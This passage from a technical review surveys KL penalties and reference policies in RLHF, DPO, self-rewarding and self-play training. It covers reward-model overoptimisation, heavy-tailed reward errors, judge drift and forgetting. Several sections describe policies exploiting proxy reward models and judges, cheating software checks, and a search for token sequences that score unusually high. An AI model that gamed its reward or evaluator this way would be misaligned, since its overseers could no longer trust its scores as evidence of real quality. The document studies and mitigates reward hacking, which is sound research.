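The constant a describes the early gain and b the later damage. The gold score in the second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

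Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which fits the exact solution, but did not improve the gold score. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

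Settling early still helps in repeated training. If every round uses the same reward model, a fixed reference keeps the policy at one point on the curve. Replacing the reference each round weakens the total penalty and can move the policy past the peak. But choosing a β that keeps the policy near the peak requires a trusted measure of quality, and a team with one could also use it to decide when to stop training.

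Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when small steps all point the same way. PPO's limit on each update slowed this growth. The limit also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

### Later tests of the penalty

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that a KL penalty could eliminate overoptimisation even with 25% label noise, but only at a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. When several reward models' scores were combined conservatively, such as by taking the lowest, a weight of 0.01 was enough and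 reduced performance only slightly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores without first reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges. Every policy eventually exploited its judge, although larger judges delayed this. For one policy and the largest judge, they also tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and exploitation was similar in all four runs.

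Their training method, GRPO, may have weakened the KL penalty. It divides differences in score between responses to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those scores. As the scores converge near the maximum, small differences therefore count as much as large ones did earlier, while the weight on the penalty stays the same. A higher weight might have prevented the exploitation, but it might also have reduced performance, as in the ensemble study.

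An anchor also preserves the starting model's faults. If a software checker gives the same reward to correct responses and to responses that cheat the check, the exact solution keeps the starting model's ratio of correct to cheating responses at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training without a penalty made cheating less common than in the starting model. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a general dilemma in which a tight anchor to a mediocre policy limits performance and a loose one permits exploitation.

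### Exploiting the reward at almost no distance

Even a strict limit on KL divergence can fail if a few rare responses have enormous reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often the starting model produces extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k.

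Their construction chooses a high threshold t and a target gain c. The new policy produces responses that score above t with probability c/t, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. These responses add at least about c to the average score. If the starting model exceeds t with probability q, the KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/q]

As t increases, the first factor shrinks. The logarithm grows, but under a heavy tail it grows too slowly to compensate, so the penalty approaches zero. The table shows the penalty for gaining 10 points under a heavy tail (q = t⁻³) and a light one (q = e⁻ᵗ).

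| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, so its true quality is essentially unchanged. The same result holds for any target above 10, at a higher threshold. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the exact solution from earlier doesn't exist because its normalising total Z is infinite. Training might not find such a policy, but the KL penalty wouldn't rule it out.

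Light-tailed errors are safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail if error depends on quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores can come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

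The same paper also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The paper then describes a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible responses.

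A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum. The construction matters when that maximum is very high, which clipping the reward to a narrow range prevents. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at KL divergence D from the reference can't raise expected reward by more than √(D/2), so 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1. But clipping also hides real differences between extreme outcomes, such as large financial losses.

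### A penalty that matches the error

KL divergence is lenient about rare responses because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. The damage from a reward error depends on the ratio itself. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy, and let

C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

C is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on those responses is at most ε·√C. C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

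Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build this divergence into DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), and clips the difference in this term between the two responses. The new term corresponds to penalising the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can give a response at most roughly 1 + R/β times its probability under the reference, whereas KL alone allows e^(R/β) times. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

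A version of their example with 100 comparisons shows the difference. Half the time, the reference gives a safe response, which has a true reward of 0.5. It gives a bad response with reward 0 in 49% of cases, and A and B in 0.5% each, where A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. There is a 13% chance that neither A nor B appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 produces B 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference's 0.255. With the mixed penalty, the optimum produces B only 3% of the time and its average true reward is 0.47. With the KL penalty alone, even the best β gives an average of only 0.42.

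With n comparisons, |Π| candidate policies and a suitably chosen β, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO falls short of a chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

√(C*·ln(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here C* is the value of C for the comparison policy. The shortfall is therefore small against any policy whose responses the data cover well, including the starting model. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons sampled from the reference, bounded implicit rewards and a set of candidates that contains the exact optimum. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. There is also a proof that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee for preferences that need not follow a single ranking.

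They tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual settings, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training is too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO did at the same β.

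*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a related penalty from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference's responses. If both have mean 0 and variance 1 there, and the policy's average proxy score is G, its true average is at least

ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. At ρ = 0.7, a policy with G = 0.8 and χ² = 1 is guaranteed a true gain of 0.13. If further training raises G to 1.2 but χ² to 4, the guaranteed value falls to −0.30. The proxy score has improved, but the evidence no longer shows that the policy has.

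### Four rounds with new reward models

All these penalties leave the reward model unchanged. Repeated training can instead replace it in each round, using new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues predicted that, if each round followed their curve from its start, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would add b·d·ln k to the gold score. Under their formula, the highest achievable gold score would grow in proportion to k. They expected the prediction to fail for very short rounds.

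In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preferences. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

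They compared three ways to start the policy in each round:

- Restarting: return to the original supervised model.
- Continuing: keep the policy from the previous round.
- Interpolating: average the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies.

Restarting was the most reliable. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, restarted policies kept positive scores even at that distance, though improvement slowed after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Continuing did worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two. Interpolation improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but some badly damaged runs never recovered. Wolf and colleagues argue that restarting limits what a policy can achieve because it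 discards earlier progress. That may be true over more rounds, but neither alternative caught up in these four.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, it also gave the reward model four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data, not the mixture. Averaging the reward models' scores or weights gave no clear improvement over the latest model at the smaller size.

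### Starting point or reference?

The success of restarting is weak evidence for a fixed reference because the experiment barely tested the reference. Its β was 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 nats carried a penalty of only 0.02 points of reward. The starting weights and the reference also changed together. The KL penalty used the original model as its reference in restarted runs and each round's starting point in interpolated runs.

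The continuing runs trained their reward models on sampled rather than pooled comparisons. The fairest baseline is therefore the restarted runs that also used sampled comparisons, and those improved every round. This makes the starting point a more likely cause of the difference than the data, but the amount of training differed too. After four rounds, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 PPO steps, while a restarted one had trained for only 6,000 since its last restart. Wolf and colleagues say the continued policies failed to recover partly because falling entropy left them with too little variety to learn from a better reward.

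Restarting removes earlier reward models' mistakes from the policy, as a fixed reference does in the exact solution. Because the penalty was nearly absent and training was limited, this effect had to come from the starting weights rather than the reference. Separating the effects of restarting and a fixed reference would require one run that continues from the last policy under a strong penalty toward the original model, and another that restarts but measures distance from the last policy.

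### When retraining can replace the anchor

In the bound ε·√C, retraining resets C to 1 at the start of a round if the latest policy generates the responses for the new comparisons, however far that policy is from the starting model. C grows again as the policy moves. Retraining can therefore replace a limit on total drift, but each round still needs a limit on how far the policy moves before the next comparisons arrive. Pooling k batches of equal size keeps C at or below k for every policy that generated one of them, so the reward model also keeps data from the region a restarted policy passes through.

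New comparisons help only if the judge is right about the new responses. Retraining repeats any bias the judge has, which is a particular risk when the model judges itself. The batches also have to be large enough. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round, while Gao and colleagues saw little learning below about 2,000 comparisons. The models differ, but batch size may be one reason pooling helped so much.

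If the policy has already lost most of its variety, a better reward model may come too late to help, as it did in the continued runs. A team can restart, as Wolf and colleagues did, or keep a penalty strong enough to prevent that loss. Without new comparisons, retraining cannot correct the reward model's errors, so the policy has to stay where the existing data are informative.

A KL penalty can also help repeated retraining converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that it might not, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, which then produces very different comparisons. With a fixed reference and exact optimisation, changing the reward gap between two responses by 0.001 changes their log-odds by 0.001/β. At β = 0.1, the log-odds change by a negligible 0.01. At the experiment's β of 0.0001, they change by 10, enough to turn even odds into about 22,000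 to 1.

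## What drifts when a model trains on its own outputs and judgements?

Self-training strengthens the feedback between a policy and its data. The model's own responses may be the only new training data. In self-rewarding methods, the same network also scores those responses, so an update to the policy can also change how it scores responses.

The policy's answers, the data it trains on, and the judge's score for the same response can therefore all drift. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference acts directly only on the policy. It limits data drift indirectly, since a policy near the reference writes similar responses. It does little to protect a judge that shares the policy's parameters, because training measures the divergence on answers to ordinary prompts, while the model judges in reply to prompts that contain a response to be scored. An update that barely changes the answers could still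 change many scores.

### When the model is its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each a score out of 5, averaged over three scoring attempts. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

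| Measure | Supervised model | After one DPO round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with humans on pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length, relative to the supervised model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Yuan and colleagues' model became a better judge without any new examples of judging. Each DPO round started from the previous round's model, which is also the reference in the usual DPO set-up. They didn't compare this with using a fixed reference, so the gains aren't evidence for either type of reference. They also warn that the model's longer responses may have raised its win rate.

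*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a longer, less encouraging experiment. It compares four rounds of self-rewarding training with four rounds of a version in which the model also judges its own judgements. In both runs, the judge's agreement with humans peaked after the second round. It was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% after successive rounds of the self-rewarding run, and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% in the other. The runs differ in how they train the judge, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy either.

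In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a drifting judge does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety prompts and used GPT-5 to check both its answers and its judgements. Flipping 15% of the model's correct judgements reduced its agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%. The first update on these labels lowered answer quality by about half a point. Over the next two rounds, quality fell another 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. When initial agreement was 17.0%, quality fell a further 48.8 points with the model judging itself and 6.0 points with the frozen judge. This comparison isolates judge drift, but it doesn't vary the reference policy.

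Self-judging could also fail without any added errors. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 89.9% to 92.2% in three rounds, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Both models started with similar answer quality, but the smaller one was a worse judge and agreed with GPT-5 only 71.8% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then protected the judge directly. Before each round, they found the parameter changes that would affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and during training they halved each update's movement in those directions. The smaller model now finished at 84.4%, still below where it started. Three stronger models scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than with normal training.

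### Can a fixed reference contain a moving judge?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple self-judging loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(ln π_t(y)/β) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round raises every probability to the same power and rescales, which favours the responses that were already most likely. This improves the model if its most likely response is also the best, and makes it worse otherwise.

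The same calculation works for a fixed reference and for a judge frozen at the starting model. In every case, the policy after n rounds is a power of the starting model π_0. The table shows the exponent and the resulting probability of a response A that starts at 60% against a single alternative.

| Reference | Judge | Power of π_0 after n rounds | A after five rounds, β = 2 | A after five rounds, β = 0.5 |
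|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Frozen | 1 + 1/β | 65% | 77% |
| Fixed | Current policy | 1 + 1/β + … + 1/βⁿ | 69% | Over 99.99% |
| Replaced every round | Frozen | 1 + n/β | 81% | 99% |
| Replaced every round | Current policy | (1 + 1/β)ⁿ | 96% | Over 99.99% |

At β = 2, the fixed reference keeps the power from exceeding 2, even though the judge keeps changing. At β = 1 or below, the power grows without limit, because the judge's preference strengthens every round while the reference's pull stays constant. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, fixing the reference would therefore not stop the growth, but freezing the judge as well would.

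This case is extreme because log-probabilities have no lower limit. With scores between 0 and 5, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, a fixed reference keeps the log-odds between two responses within 5/β of their starting value. But at β = 0.1 the log-odds can still change by 50, so the limit is too loose to matter in practice.

### Drift under an outside judge

An outside judge prevents the model from corrupting its own scores, but the policy and data can still drift. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds against a frozen reward model, using the latest checkpoint as the reference each time. The average response grew to about four times the length of the original model's. The final model beat GPT-4 in 57.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, but only 45.5% after correcting for length.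 Its Arena-Hard score fell from 22.1% after the first round to 18.1% after the third.

With a moving reference, a frozen reward model's bias toward length adds up from round to round. To counter this, Liu, Zhou and colleagues changed the DPO loss from the second round onward to subtract 0.02 from the reward for every token. The final responses were then only about 1.5 times as long as the original model's, and the length-corrected win rate rose to 50.5%. Since every version used a moving reference, the experiment doesn't show how much a fixed one would have reduced the growth in length.

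Accurate labels don't prevent a loss of variety. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with known answers. Under iterative DPO, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across tasks, accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral's 50 sampled responses to each problem became more similar in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations they used. This happened among both correct and incorrect responses. Wu and colleagues use the term "self-improvement reversal" for higher accuracy accompanied by a decline in broader abilities.

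The DPO loss, as written, uses the supervised model as the reference. If the software follows that formula, a fixed reference at β = 0.3 didn't prevent the decline in diversity. Diversity also fell under repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which uses no reference, so the cause is probably broader than DPO. The experiments never varied the reference.

They also found that the starting model could solve nearly all the newly solved problems within 64 attempts. Training had mostly made solutions the model could already produce more likely, which helps explain how accuracy could improve while variety declined.

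A changing judge can help if it learns from outside information. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, label the current policy's solutions each round, then retrained their reward model on them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% in successive rounds. The reward model also became better at finding mistakes. The paper's DPO loss uses the original model as the reference, but the experiment changes only the judge and policy between rounds, so it can't show whether the choice of reference mattered.

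### Anchoring to data

A generative model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs can gradually degrade, even if nobody judges those outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calls this decline model collapse and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Shumailov and colleagues helped bring the risk to attention in 2024.

Sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose each new model copies the response frequencies in a sample of 100 responses from the previous model. A response with 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, after which no later model can produce it. Variety, measured as the chance that two sampled responses differ, falls by an average of 1% per round, so on average 37% of the original variety remains after 100 rounds.

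*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse if each generation trains on the real data plus all the synthetic data so far. This works in the same example because the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its sampling noise adds at most 1/k² as much variance as the first batch did. The total can't exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the variance from the first batch, so about 98% of the original variety survives, however many rounds follow.

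*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the error is bounded, accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Another option is to include a fixed share of real data in every round. In the example, if 10 of every 100 responses are fresh real ones, the variance levels off at about five times that of a single round.

Preference training also selects among the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues studied this combination in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), where each model trains on outputs that people chose from the previous model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarises the result as showing that this process implicitly optimises a fixed preference and can amplify bias, and that real data stabilises it.

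The effect of real data is easiest to see when people choose responses with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. Copying their choices multiplies the old probabilities by exp(r), just as a moving reference does at β = 1. If real data make up a share ρ of the next training set, the new model is

p_(t+1)(y) = (1 − ρ) · p_t(y)·exp(r(y))/Z_t + ρ · p_data(y),

where Z_t makes the first distribution sum to 1.

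Suppose output A's reward is 1 higher than output B's, and the real data contains both equally often. Without real data in training, A's probability tends to 100%. It settles at 92% if real data makes up 10% of the training data, and at 67% if real data makes up half. A fixed reference that gives A and B equal probability leaves A at 73% when β = 1.

The two kinds of anchor differ most when the reward gap is large. If A's reward is 10 higher than B's, the fixed reference leaves B with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A 10% share of real data keeps B at 5% or more, whatever the rewards. Anchoring to data therefore gives every response in the data, good or bad, a minimum probability, whereas a large enough reward gap can outweigh the reference policy's preference for any response.

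A small share of real data also lets the people who select the outputs determine most of the training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this with image generators and found that mixing in real images moved the outputs back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount didn't protect the model from malicious selection.

People's preferences may also drift as they get used to a model's outputs. When those people are the judge, their preferences can't be frozen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* instead proposes choosing which real data to train on, and what share of the training data they make up, to steer where the model and its users' preferences end up.

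### SPIN and its fixed target

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) replaces the judge with a dataset. In each round, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, treat the dataset's answer as the winner and the previous model's answer as the loser. The previous model is also the DPO reference. They prove that exact training gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [π_data(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/β)

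Each round therefore multiplies the log-odds gap between the policy and the data by 1 − 1/β. At β = 2, the gap halves every round. Although the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, training has a fixed point, because the update is zero once the policy matches the data.

If β is below 0.5, each exact update overshoots the data by more than the last. The experiments used β = 0.1 until the final round. At that value, an exact update would multiply the gap between the model and the data by −9, so the experiments can only have worked because training stopped far short of the exact solution.

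SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 60.8%, 62.1%, 63.0% and 63.2% over four rounds. One more pass of ordinary supervised training on the dataset lowered the average to 57.2%. Chen, Deng and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised β to 5.0 in the last round, which would have slowed progress too. They didn't test a different reference policy.

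The dataset also limits what the model can learn. Li and colleagues point out that SPIN trains against the model's response even when it is as good as the dataset's or better. The implicit reward has no upper limit, so the model can overfit these misleading pairs. Their version adds a penalty that keeps the reward within fixed limits.

### Adding a fixed reference to self-play

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, added a penalty toward the original model to SPIN. The reference then becomes the familiar mixture, with weight α on the current policy and 1 − α on the original one. In the exact formula, this changes the destination. If training converges, it stops at

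π(y) ∝ π_0(y)^w · π_data(y)^(1−w), where w = β(1 − α)/[1 + β(1 − α)]

At β = 2 and α = 0.5, the policy's log-odds end halfway between those of the original model and the data. With good data and exact training, the extra anchor would therefore only keep the policy further from the data. It could help if the data are flawed or the updates are unstable.

To test the penalty, Alami and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without it, drawing the losing answers from the two latest models in both cases. They report that the penalty helped "at least on certain tasks". Drawing the losing answers from two past models instead of one also helped. SPIN's published code already did this, although the algorithm in the paper doesn't include it.

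A fixed reference has a clearer role when self-play has no target dataset. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that applies the multiplicative-weights update to language models, with a small frozen preference model as the judge. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original reference and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

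| Model | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

This is direct evidence that a fixed reference can improve self-play, and for Mistral the gain is much larger than in the INPO ablation described earlier. However, Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty, and some of the benefit may come from the model changing less, which smaller updates might also achieve.

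They also varied the type of penalty. The usual "reverse" KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's responses, while the "forward" KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's. A stronger reverse penalty raised the uncorrected win rate, a stronger forward penalty shortened the responses, and using both worked best for Mistral. Minimising the forward divergence is equivalent to supervised training on responses sampled from the reference, so the forward penalty ties the model to data as well as to a policy.

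## Which untrained abilities and behaviours does the reference protect?

The reward in preference training measures only part of what a model does. It may never measure whether the model still knows chemistry, refuses to help with a crime or can write more than one kind of story. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference discourages every change in the responses, including changes the reward doesn't measure, so it could protect these properties too. But the mathematical guarantee is weak at the distances from the reference common in language-model training, and experiments have produced conflicting results about how much the penalty helps.

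### What a KL limit guarantees

Let q be the probability of some behaviour under the reference, such as agreeing to a harmful request, and let p be its probability under the trained policy. With D = KL(π ‖ π_ref), Pinsker's inequality applies to this probability just as it did to expected reward:

|p − q| ≤ √(D/2)

The limit reaches 1 at 2 nats. No probability can change by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information at 2 nats or above.

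A sharper limit takes account of how rare the behaviour was. Sort all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Merging responses into groups can't increase a KL divergence, so

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D

The table shows the highest p that each limit allows when q = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

| KL divergence from the reference | Pinsker's inequality | Sharper limit |
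|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 22% | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 71% | 16% |
| 2 nats | 100% | 28% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 62% |
| 9.2 nats | 100% | 100% |

If the reference policy refuses a request 99.99% of the time, a model trained to 1 nat of KL divergence from it must still refuse that request at least 84% of the time.

KL divergence protects much less against losing a behaviour. Setting p = 0 in the formula gives a divergence of −ln(1 − q), so a policy can stop using a style that made up 10% of the reference's responses while diverging by only 0.11 nats.

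These are worst cases. At the exact optimum, with rewards between 0 and 1, the odds of any behaviour can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 1, a behaviour with probability 0.01% can reach only 0.027%. The actual change depends on how the behaviour correlates with reward. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a limit on the change in the probability of a safe response, which at the exact optimum is an equality:

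change in safety = Cov(s, w)/E[w], where w = exp(r/β)

Here s is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and both averages are over the reference's responses. If safety and reward are independent, safety doesn't change at any β. Otherwise, the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, this bound exceeds 1 whenever the reference solves a problem less than half the time.

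### Long responses, other prompts and moving references

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which would allow the rare behaviour to reach 62%. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats would allow 72% and 100% respectively. A behaviour that is recognisable from the opening words is better protected, because only the divergence over those words counts. Ten tokens at 0.01 nats each would limit it to 2.3%.

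Yamamoto and Kawahara use the limit on divergence, D ≤ (reward gained)/β, to argue that preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while roughly preserving what it stores. Their argument depends on the size of that ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β must be above 0.5 to guarantee a divergence below 2 nats, and above about 0.11 to guarantee anything about a behaviour with probability 0.01%.

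Training software also averages the divergence over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. If all the training prompts are mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't measure any change in how the model answers harmful requests. A KL limit on the training prompts can't guarantee that those answers are protected, because that depends on how changes to the network generalise.

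With a moving reference, even the limit on training prompts loosens each round. If the policy moves at most 1 nat from the previous policy in each round, the rare behaviour can rise from 0.01% to 16% in the first round, 79% in the second and 100% in the third. If the policy stays within 1 nat of a fixed reference, the behaviour can't exceed 16%, however many rounds of training there are.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

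Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model's distance from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO) with many settings. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less.

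The best predictor of forgetting was the forward divergence, KL(π_0 ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier that could be trained to convergence. In the classifier, reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the relationship's R² as 0.96, but it was 0.71 for language models.

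None of these reinforcement-learning runs had a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning itself keeps the policy close to the starting model, because it reweights responses that the model already produces. For a pass-or-fail reward, they prove under simplifying assumptions that training converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model succeeds 25% of the time, that divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. Supervised training can pull the model toward solutions it would almost never write. But when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image classifier on supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Their results support staying close to the starting model, but do not show that an explicit penalty is needed.

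*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty directly on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised training on general-knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on other tasks, including two safety datasets, but it lost nothing after GRPO. GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it caused similar amounts of forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

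They also found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. One Qwen model lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 nats after supervised training on its own correct answers, while a Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles diverged by 70.6 nats without losing any points. This may be partly because the two tasks require different kinds of change, since a new way of writing out arithmetic can produce a large divergence without affecting other abilities.

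Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old abilities. *CFA* (2026) reports results for vision-language models trained without a penalty toward the starting model. After learning a navigation task, a 4-billion-parameter model lost only 1 to 2 points on its worst-affected benchmark. It lost 25 to 39 points when trained on medical questions or puzzles instead, and a 2-billion-parameter model lost 40.5 points after training on navigation.

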